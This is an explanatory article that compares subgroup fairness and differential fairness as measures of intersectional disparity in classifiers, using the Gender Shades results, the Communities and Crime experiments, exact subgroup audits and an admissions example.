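# Subgroup fairness and differential fairness: measuring intersectional disparity against the population average or between the best-off and worst-off subgroups

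## Why combinations of attributes need their own measures

Subgroup fairness and differential fairness measure how unequally an automated system treats people who belong to several social groups at once, such as Black women. Two teams of computer scientists proposed them in 2018. Both measures belong to algorithmic fairness, a field that studies whether systems for lending, hiring, policing or sentencing give some groups worse results than others. According to Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, most early research looked at one characteristic at a time, comparing women with men or Black people with white people. A system can pass every such check and still treat people with a particular combination of characteristics very badly.

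A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, for which unequal treatment is a concern. A single-attribute group is everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as all women. An intersectional subgroup is everyone who shares a value on each of several protected attributes, such as Black women. A group's outcome rate is the share of its members who get a particular result. The population average is the same share taken over everyone, so larger groups affect it more.

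Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag claims as likely fraud. The model flags 20 of 100 claims from women and 20 of 100 from men. The outcome rate is 20% for both groups, so the model satisfies statistical parity, the requirement that all groups have the same rate of favourable decisions (here, not being flagged). The office later learns that 90 of the women were honest and that the model had flagged 18 of them. Only 60 of the men were honest, and the model had flagged 3 of them. Honest women therefore had a 20% chance of being flagged, and honest men had a 5% chance. These percentages are false positive rates. A group's false positive rate is the share of its members with a negative true label whom the system labels positive. A "positive" label can be bad for the person who receives it, as a fraud flag is here.

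The two requirements can conflict. If the office had known exactly who was cheating, it would have flagged 10 women and 40 men, breaking statistical parity. To restore parity, it would have to flag honest women or let cheating men go. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object to statistical parity because it can reward predictions that everyone knows to be wrong. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, take the other side. They argue that a student's grades already reflect poverty and racism, so a model that predicts grades accurately may carry that unfairness into admissions decisions. The dispute matters less for what follows, because combinations of attributes cause the same trouble for both rates.

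### A classifier that passes every single-attribute check

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. Race and gender are independent in a population split evenly by each, and a classifier (a program that sorts people into categories) accepts only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each of the four subgroups, the acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each gender, but 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for Black women and white men.

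| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who looks only at the margins of the table sees 50% everywhere and signs off, even though the disparity between the cells is as large as possible. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and note that it can be deliberate or accidental.

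A single-attribute group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so groups with the same rate can contain very different subgroup rates. With four subgroups of equal size, the classifier passes the separate checks for race and sex whenever Black men have the same rate as white women and Black women have the same rate as white men, however large the gap between those two pairs. It would pass if one pair had a rate of 70% and the other 30%, or even 100% and 0%.

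The same problem occurs with false positive rates. Suppose half of each subgroup has a negative true label. The classifier then wrongly accepts all 50 Black men with negative labels and none of the 50 Black women with negative labels, but the false positive rate is again 50% for men as a whole, and likewise for women, Black people and white people.

The same thing can happen when the subgroups differ in size. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, describe a model that labels each of 100 people in custody a drug trafficker or innocent. The group consists of 40 Black men, 20 Black women, 20 white men and 20 white women. The model labels 30 of the Black men and all of the white women as traffickers, but none of the white men or Black women. The rate is therefore 50% for each sex and each race: 30 of 60 men, 20 of 40 women, 30 of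 60 Black people and 20 of 40 white people.

### From a car factory to face analysis

Courts faced this problem long before machine learning did. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) introduced the term intersectionality for the way racism and sexism combine in the lives of Black women. One of the employment cases she used to explain it was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court rejected the claim of sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It recommended pursuing the race complaint in a separate case. It refused to consider the two together because it feared creating new protected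 classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

Crenshaw held that the experience of Black women is greater than the sum of racism and sexism, and that adding Black women to an existing framework would not be enough. Roy and colleagues report a similar criticism, that fairness researchers cite intersectionality but use it only to split groups more finely, leaving out the social hierarchies that produce the disadvantage. This criticism applies to both subgroup fairness and differential fairness, which take group labels as given and compare rates.

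Even so, finer splitting can reveal a great deal. The best-known demonstration is by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, who tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They ran the tests in April and May 2017, so the results are history and say nothing about what these companies sell today. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, rather than by race. These are the error rates Buolamwini and Gebru found, in per cent:

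| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

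This is a milder case than gerrymandering, since the single-attribute rows already show a problem, but they understate it and in one place are misleading. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people and 4.7% on lighter-skinned people, and the whole gap came from women. It did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, although the overall rates suggest that it did badly on darker-skinned men.

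Differences in image quality could have explained some of this, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where image quality was consistent and skin types varied. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one else. The researchers suggested that skin colour itself may matter less than facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

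This pattern persists in some newer gender classifiers, but not all. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of them on faces made by two versions of an image generator. InsightFace and DeepFace did worst on Black women, with accuracy as low as 39.5% and 32.5% on images from the older version and 58.5% for both on images from the newer one. The third classifier, FairFace, stayed at 95.5% or above for women of every racial category. Generated faces are a weaker test than photographs because their labels don't describe real people. Training data remains a plausible cause of the disparity. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) examined five datasets widely used for this task and found that all of them under-represent intersectional groups.

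### How quickly the subgroups multiply

The existing checks can be run on each combination of attributes as its own group, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With *p* attributes of *K* values each, there are *K*<sup>*p*</sup> subgroups. Two yes-or-no attributes give four subgroups, which is manageable, but ten give 1,024. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) uses the ten-attribute case to show that some subgroup will probably have few people in the data or none.

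Real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These combine into 2,592 subgroups, even with age left out.

The number of groups grows further if an auditor also wants to check groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as all Black people or all women of one nationality. Each of the *p* attributes can then take any of its *K* values or stay unspecified, which gives (*K* + 1)<sup>*p*</sup> − 1 groups, excluding the case where nothing is specified. Three yes-or-no attributes yield 8 full combinations but 26 groups in total, and ten yield 1,024 and 59,048. Foulds and colleagues compare these two growth rates, and the second is much faster. Computing time also becomes an obstacle. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a large family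 of subgroups for a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning heuristics often work in practice.

Each added attribute divides the same number of people into smaller subgroups. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) show this in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* with Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census that researchers use for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When the data is split by gender, the smaller group has 9,216 people. When it is split by gender and nationality, the smallest subgroup has 963. Adding race reduces the smallest subgroup to 5 people, so few that changing the decision for one of them moves the subgroup's outcome rate by 20 percentage points.

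Small subgroups also tend to have few cases of the outcome being studied. Roy and colleagues divided the same dataset by race, gender and age, with only two values for each. The data included 22,856 older white men, about half the total, and 555 young Black women, of whom nine earned more than $50,000. An auditor would have only those nine people from which to judge how a model treats high earners in that subgroup.

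The same difficulty arose in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, one of the cases Crenshaw discusses. A Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions, and the court would not let her represent all the women at the company because she had complained as a Black woman. She could therefore use only statistics on Black women. The court estimated that promoting two of them to supervisor would have brought the numbers to the expected level, and it was unwilling to find discrimination based on so small a shortfall. Crenshaw concluded that Moore could not have proved her case with a sample of that size even if she had shown that qualified Black women were available.

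An auditor can't simply treat each combination of attributes as a new group and carry on as before. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives two reasons: the number of combinations grows exponentially, and the data on them is sparse. Any measure for combinations has to reduce a long list of rates, some of them unreliable, to one number.

### The average, or the best and the worst

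Disparity among subgroups can be measured against the population average or between the best-off and worst-off subgroups. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) gives an example in which white men get a favourable decision 50% of the time, non-white men 40%, white women 30% and non-white women 20%. If the four subgroups are equally large, the average is 35% and non-white women fall 15 points below it. The gap between the best-off and worst-off subgroups is 30 points.

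A comparison with the average depends on how large each group is. Suppose white men make up 70% of the population and the other three groups 10% each. Each group's rate is the same as before, but the average rises to 44%, so non-white women are now 24 points below it and white men only 6 points above. A large group is close to the average partly because it contributes most of it. The gap between the best-off and worst-off groups is 30 points in both populations, but it doesn't measure how the groups in the middle fare. The rates for non-white men and white women could move anywhere between 20% and 50% without changing it.

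*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead compares each subgroup with the rest of the population, so that nobody is on both sides of the comparison. It also checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

Subgroup fairness, from Kearns and colleagues, compares subgroups with the population average, while differential fairness, from Foulds and colleagues, compares the best-off subgroup with the worst-off. The two measures also differ in three other ways, which makes it harder to see what the choice of reference point does.

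One difference between the measures is how they treat subgroup size. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, which this report calls the size weight. In the lopsided population above, this turns the 24-point shortfall of non-white women into 2.4 and the 6-point advantage of white men into 4.2, so the subgroup with the largest gap no longer has the largest score. They use the weight because rates for small subgroups are hard to estimate, and without it a handful of people could determine the result. Foulds and colleagues leave the weight out because minorities are often the people a fairness measure is supposed to protect.

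The measures also differ in how they express a gap and in which outcomes they count. Kearns and colleagues subtract one rate from another and look at a single outcome, such as acceptance. Foulds and colleagues divide one rate by another and do so for every outcome, including refusals. In a yes-or-no decision, the choice of outcome can greatly change the ratio but doesn't affect the size of the difference. If one subgroup's acceptance rate is 99% and another's is 96%, the gap is 3 percentage points whether one counts acceptances or refusals. But the first subgroup is only 1.03 times as likely to be accepted, while the second is four times as likely to be refused.

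## The Communities and Crime experiment: comparing subgroups with the population average

Kearns and colleagues tested subgroup fairness on records of 1,994 communities in the United States. They trained a model to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime, and limited how far any subgroup's false alarm rate could differ from the population average. They weighted each difference by the subgroup's size, which affects almost every number they reported.

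### Population share times distance from the average

For each group that a classifier should protect, let α be the group's share of the population and β the distance between its acceptance rate and the population average. The classifier satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ if α × β is at most γ for every group. If a group makes up 20% of the population and its acceptance rate is 15 percentage points below average, its α × β score is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The classifier then fails at γ = 0.02, but passes at γ = 0.05 if no other group scores above 0.05. Researchers also use γ for a classifier's highest score across the groups, and a lower value is fairer.

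Those definitions of α and β are for statistical parity. In the false-positive version, β is the absolute difference between the group's false positive rate and that of the whole population. The weight α becomes the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a negative true label. If a group makes up 20% of the population and half its members have negative labels, α is 0.1.

Another way to write the score uses the gap between the group and everyone else. Write *p* for the average, *a* for the group's rate and *b* for the rate of everyone else. Then:

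- The average is *p* = α*a* + (1 − α)*b*.
- Subtracting *a* from both sides gives *p* − *a* = (1 − α)(*b* − *a*).
- Multiplying by α and ignoring the sign gives αβ = α(1 − α) × |*a* − *b*|.

A group's score is therefore the gap between the group and everyone else, multiplied by α(1 − α). The multiplier peaks at 0.25, when the group is half the population, and shrinks towards zero for very small and very large groups. No classifier can have a γ above 0.25, and a group always has the same score as the rest of the population taken together.

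The score is also the absolute covariance between group membership and the classifier's decision. Let *G* equal 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let *D* equal 1 for people the classifier accepts and 0 for those it refuses. The covariance of *G* and *D* is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. The mean of the product is the share of people who are both members and accepted, α*a*, and the product of the means is α*p*. The covariance is therefore α(*a* − *p*), and its absolute value is αβ. So γ is the largest such absolute covariance across the groups. The false-positive score is the same quantity computed only among people with negative labels, then multiplied by their share of the population.

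Covariances add across non-overlapping subgroups. If Black women have a signed score of −0.03 and white women one of −0.02, women as a whole score −0.05. Scores with opposite signs cancel, which is how a gerrymandered classifier passes single-attribute checks. Combining several disadvantaged subgroups gives a score larger in magnitude than any of theirs, and splitting a group more finely tends to make the scores smaller. The value of γ therefore depends heavily on which groups are on the list.

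### How the size weight treats a small minority

Foulds and colleagues object to the weight with a simple example. A classifier gives the favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Those rates stay fixed while the minority's share of the population changes:

| Minority's share | Population average | Minority's distance from average | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 69.3 points | 0.007 |
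| 10% | 73% | 63 points | 0.063 |
| 50% | 45% | 35 points | 0.175 |

Each person's treatment is the same in every row, but γ is 25 times as high in the last row as in the first. γ rises even though the minority's distance from the average falls. Differential fairness would have the same value in every row.

By the identity above, a group's score can never exceed α(1 − α). If a classifier refuses every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and accepts everyone else, the group's score is 0.0099, which is still allowed at γ = 0.01. Foulds and colleagues found that group scores in census data also tended to rise with group size. Since γ is the highest score of any group, a small minority will seldom determine it.

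They grant that one could defend the weight on utilitarian grounds, since reducing unfairness for a large group benefits more people. But they reply that total utility can be high while many people have little of it. They hold that subgroup fairness fails to protect minorities in the way intersectional scholars have asked for, though they don't reject it altogether.

Kearns and colleagues weight each group's distance from the average by its share of the population because small groups' rates are hard to estimate. If a classifier accepts people at a 50% rate regardless of group, then in a sample of 10,000 people the estimated distance will typically be off by about 5 percentage points for a group of 100 and about half a point for a group of 5,000. Multiplying by population share reverses the order, making the typical error in the score about 0.0005 for the small group and 0.0025 for the large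 one.

This makes it possible to estimate the scores of a huge number of groups at once. The result is a uniform convergence theorem, meaning that a single error bound holds for every group on the list and every classifier under consideration. The bound depends on the VC dimension of the groups and of the classifiers. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of data points that the rules can split in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the family is. With *m* people in the sample, the error is at most of the order of

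√((VC dimension of classifiers + VC dimension of groups) × log *m* / *m*),

plus a term for the chosen level of confidence. What counts is the flexibility of the family, which grows far more slowly than the number of groups. With *d* yes-or-no attributes there are at least 2<sup>*d*</sup> groups, but the sample needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to *d*. Doubling the number of attributes squares the number of groups and roughly doubles the sample.

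But the list can't include every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, and an auditor could always identify those people afterwards. Kearns and colleagues therefore allow only groups defined by applying a limited family of rules to protected attributes.

The theorem covers only the product αβ, not β itself, which matters for the dispute with Foulds and colleagues. Suppose an auditor knows every score to within 0.005. That fixes the distance from the average to within 1 percentage point for a group that makes up half the population, but only to within 50 points for a group that makes up 1%. A low γ on a large sample is therefore good evidence that no large group fares much worse than average, but almost no evidence about small groups. Foulds and colleagues point out that one could drop the weight and keep the rest of the definition,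 but then the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Why finding the worst group is hard

Checking one group takes a single calculation, so an auditor can go through a few thousand groups one by one. With millions of groups, or infinitely many, the auditor has to find the worst group without checking each one.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a well-studied problem in learning theory. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people, and someone guesses its decisions from membership of one group. They guess "accepted" for members and "refused" for everyone else, or the reverse if the group is accepted less often than average. Each guess is right with probability ½ + 2αβ, so 70% of guesses are right for a group with a score of 0.1, and all of them are right at the maximum score of 0.25. Finding the group with the highest unfairness score therefore means finding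 the group whose membership best predicts the decision.

Learning theorists call the search for such a predictor weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that a perfect predictor exists, and "weak" because the learner only has to do somewhat better than a coin toss whenever some rule in the family does. They had already shown that the problem is intractable for quite simple families of rules, including conjunctions, such as "female and Black and over 60", and linear thresholds, which test whether a weighted sum of a person's attributes passes a cutoff. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit for these groups in a reasonable time on every possible dataset.

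The equivalence also helps auditors because it holds for each dataset. If an ordinary learning method can predict a classifier's decisions from protected attributes on some dataset, it can also audit the classifier on that dataset. Machine learning predicts well from data despite the worst-case theory. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as their learning method.

### A game between a Learner and an Auditor

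An audit only finds a violation. To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs. The Learner picks a classifier and tries to keep its error low. The Auditor picks a group and tries to show that the classifier treats it unfairly. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Learner fits a classifier that minimises its error plus the penalties accumulated so far. In the first round there are none, so it simply fits the most accurate classifier it can.
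2. The Auditor takes all the Learner's classifiers to date, averages their decisions, and searches for the group with the highest α × β.
3. If that score is above the permitted γ, the Auditor adds a penalty for that group. If it is below, the Auditor adds nothing.
4. The Learner fits a new classifier against the average of all the Auditor's moves, and the next round begins.

The penalties change how heavily the Learner's mistakes count. Kearns and colleagues set the maximum penalty at 10. Suppose the whole penalty falls on one group that contains a tenth of the low-crime communities and gets too many false alarms. A false alarm inside the group now has ten times its usual weight (1 + 10 × 0.9), while one outside it has no weight (1 − 10 × 0.1). The Learner can then narrow the gap by raising fewer false alarms in the group, more elsewhere, or both. Either change counts as an improvement under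 subgroup fairness.

The final model is the whole collection of classifiers. For each new case, the system picks one at random and uses its answer, so the fairness guarantee applies to the average over these picks. A solution always exists, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a γ of zero.

Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game, in which the Learner adds random noise to its choices, comes close to the lowest possible error in a manageable number of rounds. The proof assumes that both players can solve their own problems perfectly, which the hardness result rules out in general. The experiments used a simpler version without noise, called fictitious play, which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. Both players used regression as a shortcut. It was therefore an open question whether the method would work on real data.

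### What happened to error and γ

The Communities and Crime dataset combines the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. It has 122 features for each community. Kearns and colleagues labelled the 30% of communities with the most violent crime as high-crime, so a model that always predicted low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. They treated 18 features as protected. Most described race, such as the percentage of residents in each racial group, and a few were related to race, such as the share of residents who spoke English poorly.

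Each group in this experiment is a set of communities defined by a linear threshold on the 18 features. One group might consist of communities with many white residents, few Black residents and a low average income among Hispanic residents. A false positive is a low-crime community that the model labels high-crime. The researchers chose this dataset partly because its many continuous protected features define an enormous number of groups.

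Most runs had flattened out by 6,000 rounds, and most had roughly converged by 8,000. Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of models by changing the permitted γ. The most accurate model had an error of about 0.12 and a γ of 0.025, while the fairest had an error of about 0.21 and no unfairness that the Auditor could find. Compared with always predicting low crime, the most accurate model reduced error by 18 percentage points and the fairest by 9, so eliminating measured unfairness meant giving up half of the improvement in accuracy.

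Most of the reduction in γ came with a much smaller loss of accuracy than that. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) used this dataset again and added three others, which cover who passes the bar exam, who earns over $50,000 (the Adult census data), and how students do in a course. They also trained models to equalise false positive rates only across groups defined by a single attribute, then audited those models for subgroup fairness.

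| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Training for subgroup fairness | Training on single attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | γ fell from 0.026 to under 0.005; error rose from 0.12 to 0.16 | Fell further behind as the fairness demand tightened |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Error rose steadily as γ fell | Almost as good |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | No convergence after about 180,000 rounds, but some useful compromises | Considerably worse |
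| Student | 396 | 5 | γ fell to 0; error rose by about 2 points | γ reached 0.002 at best; error rose by more than 3 points |

In Communities and Crime, for a group with a weight of 10%, the drop in γ from 0.026 to 0.005 is equivalent to cutting a gap in false positive rates from 26 points to 5. For a group with a weight of 1%, a γ of 0.005 still allows a gap of 50 points.

The last column shows that equal treatment of single-attribute groups produced equal treatment of their combinations only in the Law School data. If this usually happened, the more elaborate method would be unnecessary. Having few protected attributes doesn't explain the Law School result, because the Adult data had even fewer and the single-attribute models did badly there. Fairness gerrymandering can therefore arise in ordinary training.

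Kearns and colleagues measured error and γ on the same records they had used for training, because they wanted to study the algorithm's behaviour and not how well it generalises. They acknowledge that this is a weakness. A γ of zero on the 396 students in the training data is weak evidence that γ would also be zero for other students.

Another weakness is that the Auditor relies on regression, so it may miss a group treated worse than the one it finds. The unfairness it finds is real, but its γ is only a lower bound. To check for such groups, the researchers repeated the Communities and Crime experiment with two protected features, the percentages of white and Black residents. With only two, they could lay a grid over the possible thresholds and score 400 groups directly. The model trained without fairness constraints had a maximum score of 0.028, and 61% of the groups scored above 0.02.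 Communities with many white and relatively few Black residents got more false alarms than average, while mostly Black communities got fewer.

The Learner overcorrected at first. By round 7 the pattern had reversed, with more false alarms for predominantly Black communities, and by round 13 it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 no group on the grid scored above 0.0028, so the Auditor had not missed anything serious in this small case. The same check can't be done with 18 features, because an equally fine grid would be far too large to search.

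### Searches that can prove they found the worst subgroup

Later work has mostly replaced linear thresholds with conjunctions of attributes, which match the ordinary idea of an intersectional subgroup. Conjunctions divide the Communities and Crime data into many small subgroups. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, converted 18 protected features into yes-or-no attributes. Of the 262,144 possible combinations of all 18, only 1,180 occur in the data, and only five of those each contain more than 1% of the communities.

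None of the 1,175 small combinations can score above 0.01, however badly a model treats it. But if hundreds of them share an attribute and each does slightly worse than average, every one passes while the group defined by that attribute fails. This may be why Kim and colleagues found larger single-attribute disparities when they trained a model (by gradient descent) to reduce only the worst weighted gap among full combinations. Their own method also includes single-attribute groups, pairs of attributes and all sufficiently large subgroups. It did better on single-attribute fairness but offered no guarantee for the smallest subgroups, even when they lowered the minimum subgroup size.

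If subgroups are defined by conjunctions, an auditor can also search them exactly. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that compares the make-up of two populations, such as the people a model accepts and the people it refuses, or a training dataset and the census. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is the largest difference, across all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of one population and its share of the other. A subgroup can specify any number of the protected attributes, so "women" and "Black women over 60" are both subgroups.

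Many standard ways of measuring the distance between two populations need a sample that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Němeček and colleagues proved that theirs needs one that grows only linearly. With *k* yes-or-no attributes and at least *N* people from each population, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

4 × √((2*k* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*N*),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The growth rate is good, but the bound itself is loose. For 14 attributes, 10,000 people from each population and 95% confidence, it comes to 0.16, which is larger than many disparities worth finding. With 100,000 people it is 0.05. In their experiments the estimates settled down on much smaller samples than this worst-case bound suggests.

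To find the worst subgroup, they used mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible condition, such as "female", gets a variable that is 1 if the condition is part of the subgroup's description and 0 if it isn't. Constraints make a person count as a member exactly when they meet all the chosen conditions. A general-purpose solver then searches for the conditions that give the largest discrepancy. It can discard whole families of subgroups by showing that none of them could have a larger discrepancy than the largest found so far. When it finishes, the auditor has a proof that no worse subgroup exists in the data, which regression can't provide.

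Němeček and colleagues tested this on ten comparisons drawn from 2018 US Census data. Five compared Californians with different outcomes, such as people earning more than $50,000 and people earning less. The others compared pairs of states, such as Hawaii and Maine. The samples ranged from about 10,000 to 380,000 people, and the number of subgroups from about 1,200 to more than 5 billion. With a limit of 10 minutes per search and a minimum subgroup size of ten people, the solver proved that it had found the worst subgroup in all but 13 runs. Those 13 runs used three datasets with both many attributes and many people. A Python toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), lets auditors run the same search.

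*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that a subgroup's discrepancy between accepted and refused people equals its γ score divided by the product of the acceptance and refusal rates. This is because the covariance equals both α(1 − α) times the gap in acceptance rates between members and non-members, and the product of the acceptance and refusal rates times the gap in the subgroup's share between accepted and refused people.

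In Foulds and colleagues' example with a 10% minority, minority members are 1.4% of the people who get the favourable outcome and 33.3% of those who don't. Multiplying the difference, 0.32, by the overall rates of favourable and unfavourable outcomes (0.73 × 0.27) gives 0.063, the same γ as before. The product of these two rates is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is always worst on both measures, but their values can differ greatly. If a programme accepts only 1% of applicants, γ can't exceed 0.0099 even if every successful applicant comes from one subgroup. A fixed limit on γ is therefore looser for rare outcomes as well as for small groups.

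The same paper tested the 2018 Auditor more severely than its designers had. The researchers drew 50,000 people from each of five Californian census datasets and gave the solver up to 10,000 seconds to search for the most unfair group, using people's true outcomes in place of a model's decisions. Even when it used linear thresholds, as the original Auditor does, the solver consistently found groups with notably higher scores than the Auditor had found. The comparison somewhat favours the solver, because it often started from the Auditor's own answer. Still, the Auditor had missed worse groups, so a model could pass its audit at a given γ when it should have failed.

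Conjunctions also make the result easier to understand. In data on travel time to work, the worst conjunction was white women, while the worst linear group was defined by a formula with 18 coefficients, which made it hard to tell who belonged to it. It is unsurprising that the worst conjunction was so broad, because the size weight favors larger groups.

For training, the researchers replaced the Auditor's regression with the exact search. The solver proposes a classifier, and the search looks for a subgroup whose score exceeds the permitted γ. If it finds one, the solver adds a rule that forbids this violation and looks for a new classifier. The researchers trained linear models on 10,000 people from each dataset, tested them on another 10,000, and set γ at 0.01 for false positives (0.005 for the Mobility data, where an unconstrained model already met the 0.01 limit). They limited training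 to four hours and each search to five minutes.

| Californian dataset | Protected attributes | Possible subgroups | Average number of subgroups that needed a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel Time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public Coverage | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

No run needed rules for more than 47 subgroups, even with linear thresholds, largely because the limit weights each subgroup's disparity by its size. At γ = 0.01, a subgroup can break the limit only if more than 100 of the 10,000 people in the training data belong to it and have negative true labels. The vast majority of the 56 million subgroups are too small to break it, so the solver never has to deal with them. The size weight therefore speeds up training, but it also gives small minorities little protection.

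The models lost a modest amount of accuracy, and in some datasets almost none. They kept to the limit on the training data but usually exceeded it slightly on new people, mostly by less than half of the limit. The original game did worse on the Public Coverage data, where it had lower accuracy and exceeded the limit even in training. The exact method works only for simple models, which is its main drawback. When the researchers tried classifiers made of three rules instead of one, the solver sometimes ran out of time before finding a model that performed well. They suggest using the exact search only to find violations and training larger models with other methods.

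## A university admissions table: comparing the best-off and worst-off subgroups

Foulds and colleagues wanted a measure in which a small minority counts as much as a large group. They illustrate differential fairness with admissions to an imaginary University X, whose applicants belong to two races and two genders. The numbers come from a medical study of kidney stone treatments, with the labels changed:

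| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, yet gender B has the higher rate overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 75% of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate, compared with 23% of gender B's. An auditor who looked only at gender would miss the reversal and conclude that the university favours gender B.

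### The highest rate against the lowest

Write P(*y* | *i*) for the share of subgroup *i* that gets outcome *y*. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome and every pair of subgroups *i* and *j*,

e<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ P(*y* | *i*) / P(*y* | *j*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>.

At ε = 0, all subgroups have identical rates. At ε = 0.1, no subgroup can be more than 1.11 times as likely as another to get a given outcome, and at ε = 1 the limit is 2.72 times. The full definition requires the limit to hold under every distribution of applicants that an auditor considers plausible, but Foulds and colleagues usually assume just one.

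The ratio comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, which also divides one selection rate by another. The sliding scale comes from differential privacy, a standard for data analysis under which changing one person's record can barely affect the result.

Checking every pair is unnecessary. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a limit on differences: log P(*y* | *i*) and log P(*y* | *j*) may differ by at most ε. The two subgroups that differ most are always the ones with the highest and lowest rates, so the condition reduces to

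log(highest rate of *y*) − log(lowest rate of *y*) ≤ ε, for each outcome *y*.

A system's measured ε is the largest of these values across the outcomes. University X has two outcomes:

- **Admission.** The highest rate is 93.1% and the lowest 68.8%. Their ratio is 1.354, and its natural logarithm is 0.303.
- **Refusal.** The highest rate is 31.3% (25 of 80) and the lowest 6.9% (6 of 87). Their ratio is 4.53, and its logarithm is 1.511.

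So ε is 1.511, and the refusal rates determine it. In a yes-or-no decision, the same two subgroups have the highest and lowest rates for both outcomes, because the subgroup with the highest admission rate has the lowest refusal rate. Refusal rates determine ε when the highest and lowest admission rates add up to more than 100%, as they do here, and admission rates determine it when the sum is below 100%.

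*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) makes the same kind of comparison without the logarithm, dividing the lowest subgroup value by the highest. The result is 0.74 for admissions and 0.22 for refusals, where 1 would mean equality. The method works with any fairness metric, including error rates. According to Gohar and Cheng, other researchers have similarly extended differential fairness by replacing outcome rates with measures such as false positive rates.

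### Five criteria for an intersectional measure

Foulds and colleagues started from what legal and feminist scholars mean by intersectionality. They concluded that a measure should meet five criteria:

1. It considers several protected attributes.
2. It protects every intersectional subgroup, such as Black women.
3. It also protects single-attribute groups, such as women.
4. It protects minorities, who often suffer most from discrimination.
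5. It corrects systematic differences between groups, which they assume to result from structural oppression, and doesn't write those differences into decisions.

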